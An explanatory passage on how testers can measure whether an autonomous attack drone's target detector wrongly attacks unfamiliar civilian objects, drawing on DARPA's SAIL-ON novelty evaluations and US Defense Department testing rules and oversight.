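Developers can test how a detector handles new objects by keeping some types out of its training. With pictures of 30 civilian vehicle types, they could train 30 detectors, leaving a different type out of each, and test each detector on the type it has never seen. If none of the 30 types caused trouble, the rule of three would suggest that at most about 10% of new types would, provided the new types resemble the 30 as much as the 30 resemble one another. Sorting the types by their resemblance to a target such as a tank, as Montoya and colleagues did with near and far objects, would also show how quickly errors increase with that resemblance.

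Testers can also fly the complete drone without a warhead and record each decision to attack without carrying it out. This tests the camera, the detector, the unfamiliarity check and the guidance software together, which matters because technical measures of a system's parts may not correlate directly with how it performs in operation (CNAS, 2025). If the drone encounters 200 unfamiliar objects per search, 30 flights over 30 different areas would supply 6,000 encounters. Thirty flights over the same area would mostly show the same 200 objects again, which can support a limit no lower than 1.5%.

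Testers also have to establish what each object was. A person who checks only the drone's distant pictures may make the same mistake as the drone, such as taking a tractor for a tank, so the object has to be seen from closer up or visited on the ground. Unless the drone flies most of its attack before breaking off, the recording won't contain the close views its last decision depends on. Flights over friendly territory are the easiest to arrange, but they may not capture what is different across the front line.

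### SAIL-ON and hidden novelty

Developers who choose their own test objects tend to choose ones they have already thought about. DARPA tried to prevent this in its Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme. At the launch, DARPA (2019) asked for algorithms that could identify and respond to new situations, and for software that would generate such situations.

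The programme ran until 2023, with ten teams building AI agents and six evaluating them. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes a firewall between the two groups, so that neither an agent nor its designers could know in advance what the agent would face. Most of the tasks were games, including Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds, but the programme also tested image and activity recognition and used a military simulation.

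*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the team's software, which could change the board, dice or rules of Monopoly in hundreds of ways. One change gave the most expensive property a colour of its own, so that a player could build on it without first buying its neighbour. Agents had to react during play, without stopping to retrain.

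Each trial began with ordinary games. At a point unknown to the agent, the evaluators introduced a change that lasted for the rest of the trial. A trial counted as correctly detected only if the agent raised the alarm after the change and not before. The evaluators also recorded how long detection took and how often agents raised false alarms. They measured the agent's reaction with two ratios:

reaction = agent's performance after the change / baseline's performance before it

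improvement = agent's performance after / (agent's performance after + baseline's performance after)

The baseline was a strong ordinary agent with no means of handling novelty. If the baseline won 80% of games before the change and 40% after, and the new agent won 60% after, the reaction score would be 0.75 and the improvement score 0.6. An improvement score of 0.5 means the new agent did only as well as the baseline.

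*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent evaluation in which one Monopoly agent won 76% of games before any change.

| Change | Difficulty | Trials detected | Best competitor | Games won after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New class of object | Easy | 40% | 20% | 71% |
| New class of object | Medium | 47% | 20% | 65% |
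| New class of object | Hard | 48% | 24% | 29% |
| New attribute, such as a colour or price | Easy | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| New attribute | Medium | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| New attribute | Hard | 75% | 20% | 62% |
| New representation, such as a different layout | Easy | 52% | 3% | 75% |
| New representation | Medium | 32% | 13% | 78% |
| New representation | Hard | 32% | 20% | 82% |

The agent noticed new classes of object, the closest match to a harvester on a battlefield, in fewer than half of the trials. These are mid-programme results from a board game, so the percentages don't apply to a drone, but they show how much the detection rate depends on what the evaluators choose to change.

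The agent detected the hard layout changes in only a third of trials but still won 82% of its games. Holder and colleagues found the same pattern more widely, and some agents coped well because their methods never depended on what changed. A detector that does not respond to a harvester is safe in the same way, without recognising that the harvester is new.

Other findings are less encouraging for a drone. A Monopoly agent can learn about a change by continuing to play, but Holder and colleagues concluded that an agent that only interprets images needs outside feedback, such as correct labels for some of the new pictures. A drone without a radio link gets no such feedback. The changes in SAIL-ON also lasted for several games, so an agent had time to gather evidence, whereas a drone may meet one harvester and have seconds to decide. In *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physics puzzles based on Angry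 Birds, an agent needs at least one task to detect a change, and for a one-way drone that task may be the attack.

The evaluators graded their changes as easy, medium or hard, according to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023). But Holder and colleagues report that the programme found no clear way to measure difficulty in advance, partly because difficulty depends on the agent. Similarly, how closely an object resembles a tank only roughly predicts whether it will fool a particular detector.

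*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a military simulation in which an agent scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a justified abort and 0 for a failure. To maximise its score, the agent should continue whenever its chance of winning is above 50%. By Chow's rule, this means that the loss from failing instead of aborting is no greater than the gain from winning instead of aborting. The measures listed for the first scenario include friendly casualties but not harm to civilians, so a weapon's designers would need a different scale.

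### What US rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) applies part of SAIL-ON's approach to the operational testing of military AI. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see. The set must include out-of-distribution (unfamiliar) samples and should grow over time. The manual doesn't specify how many such samples testers need, how closely they should resemble targets or what error rate is acceptable. It also excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so it offers little help in testing a drone that uses a general multimodal model as its checker.

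Directive 3000.09 doesn't supply the missing number either, although it makes the Department of Defense's research chief responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. An urgent waiver under the directive removes the senior review, in which officials confirm that testing was adequate, but the system must still be tested. A guidebook on testing autonomous systems may offer more detailed advice. An undated page from the Department of War, as the Department of Defense is now called, describes it as still in development.

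How well the Pentagon enforces these rules depends heavily on its operational test office, which also sits on the working group that advises the senior reviewers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut nearly 100 civilian posts from the office in 2025. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 active projects on one fast-track route for new weapons, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. A cheap drone that an army wants quickly is a natural candidate for such a route.

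Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the results. If testers published their unfamiliar objects, developers could train on them and an enemy could copy the ones that fooled the drone. Holder and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with SAIL-ON, where hiding the changes was essential but made results difficult for other scientists to verify. An army could still publish how many distinct non-targets it used, who chose them and how many of each kind the drone reported as targets. Without those details, outsiders can learn almost nothing from a claim of 99% accuracy about how the drone would classify a tractor. A US Senate committee has approved a bill that would create a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The repository could include unfamiliar objects that no tester had thought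 of, if the drones that met them left any record.

### After retraining or a move

Retraining can change a detector's response to any object, including ones it used to reject. A clean test of 6,000 objects therefore supports a claim only about the version tested, not a retrained one. The same caution applies when engineers compress the network to fit a small computer, and the manual tells testers to consider the effects of compression.

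Rerunning a detector on 6,000 saved pictures takes two minutes at 20 milliseconds each. The result counts as fresh evidence only if the developers haven't used those pictures to improve the detector. Once they add a picture of a misclassified excavator to the training data, a correct answer on that picture shows only that the detector has learned it. Repeated attempts at the test also weaken the evidence, even if no test picture enters training. If a developer submits 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 0.05% and errors independent of the others', each version has a 5% chance of making no errors on 6,000 objects, but the chance that at least one of them makes no errors is 64%.

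Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after changes to a weapon, to check that the changes haven't degraded critical safety features. It also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. It is hard to meet both requirements, because a unit that discovers its drones attacking a new kind of harvester wants a fix within days, and collecting thousands of new non-targets for the tests takes far longer.

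The same detector can have a different average error rate in another region because it encounters a different mix of objects. Testers can recalculate the average if they have kept separate error rates for each kind of object. Suppose a detector reports 0.4% of civilian vehicles and 0.01% of all other unfamiliar objects as targets. If vehicles make up a tenth of the unfamiliar objects, the overall rate is about 0.05%. In a region where they make up six tenths, it is about 0.24%, nearly five times as high. The calculation assumes that the error rate for lorries is the same in desert light as in a Ukrainian field, which testers would have to check. They could not do this calculation for a port full of straddle carriers and container cranes, because they would have no earlier error rates for those objects.
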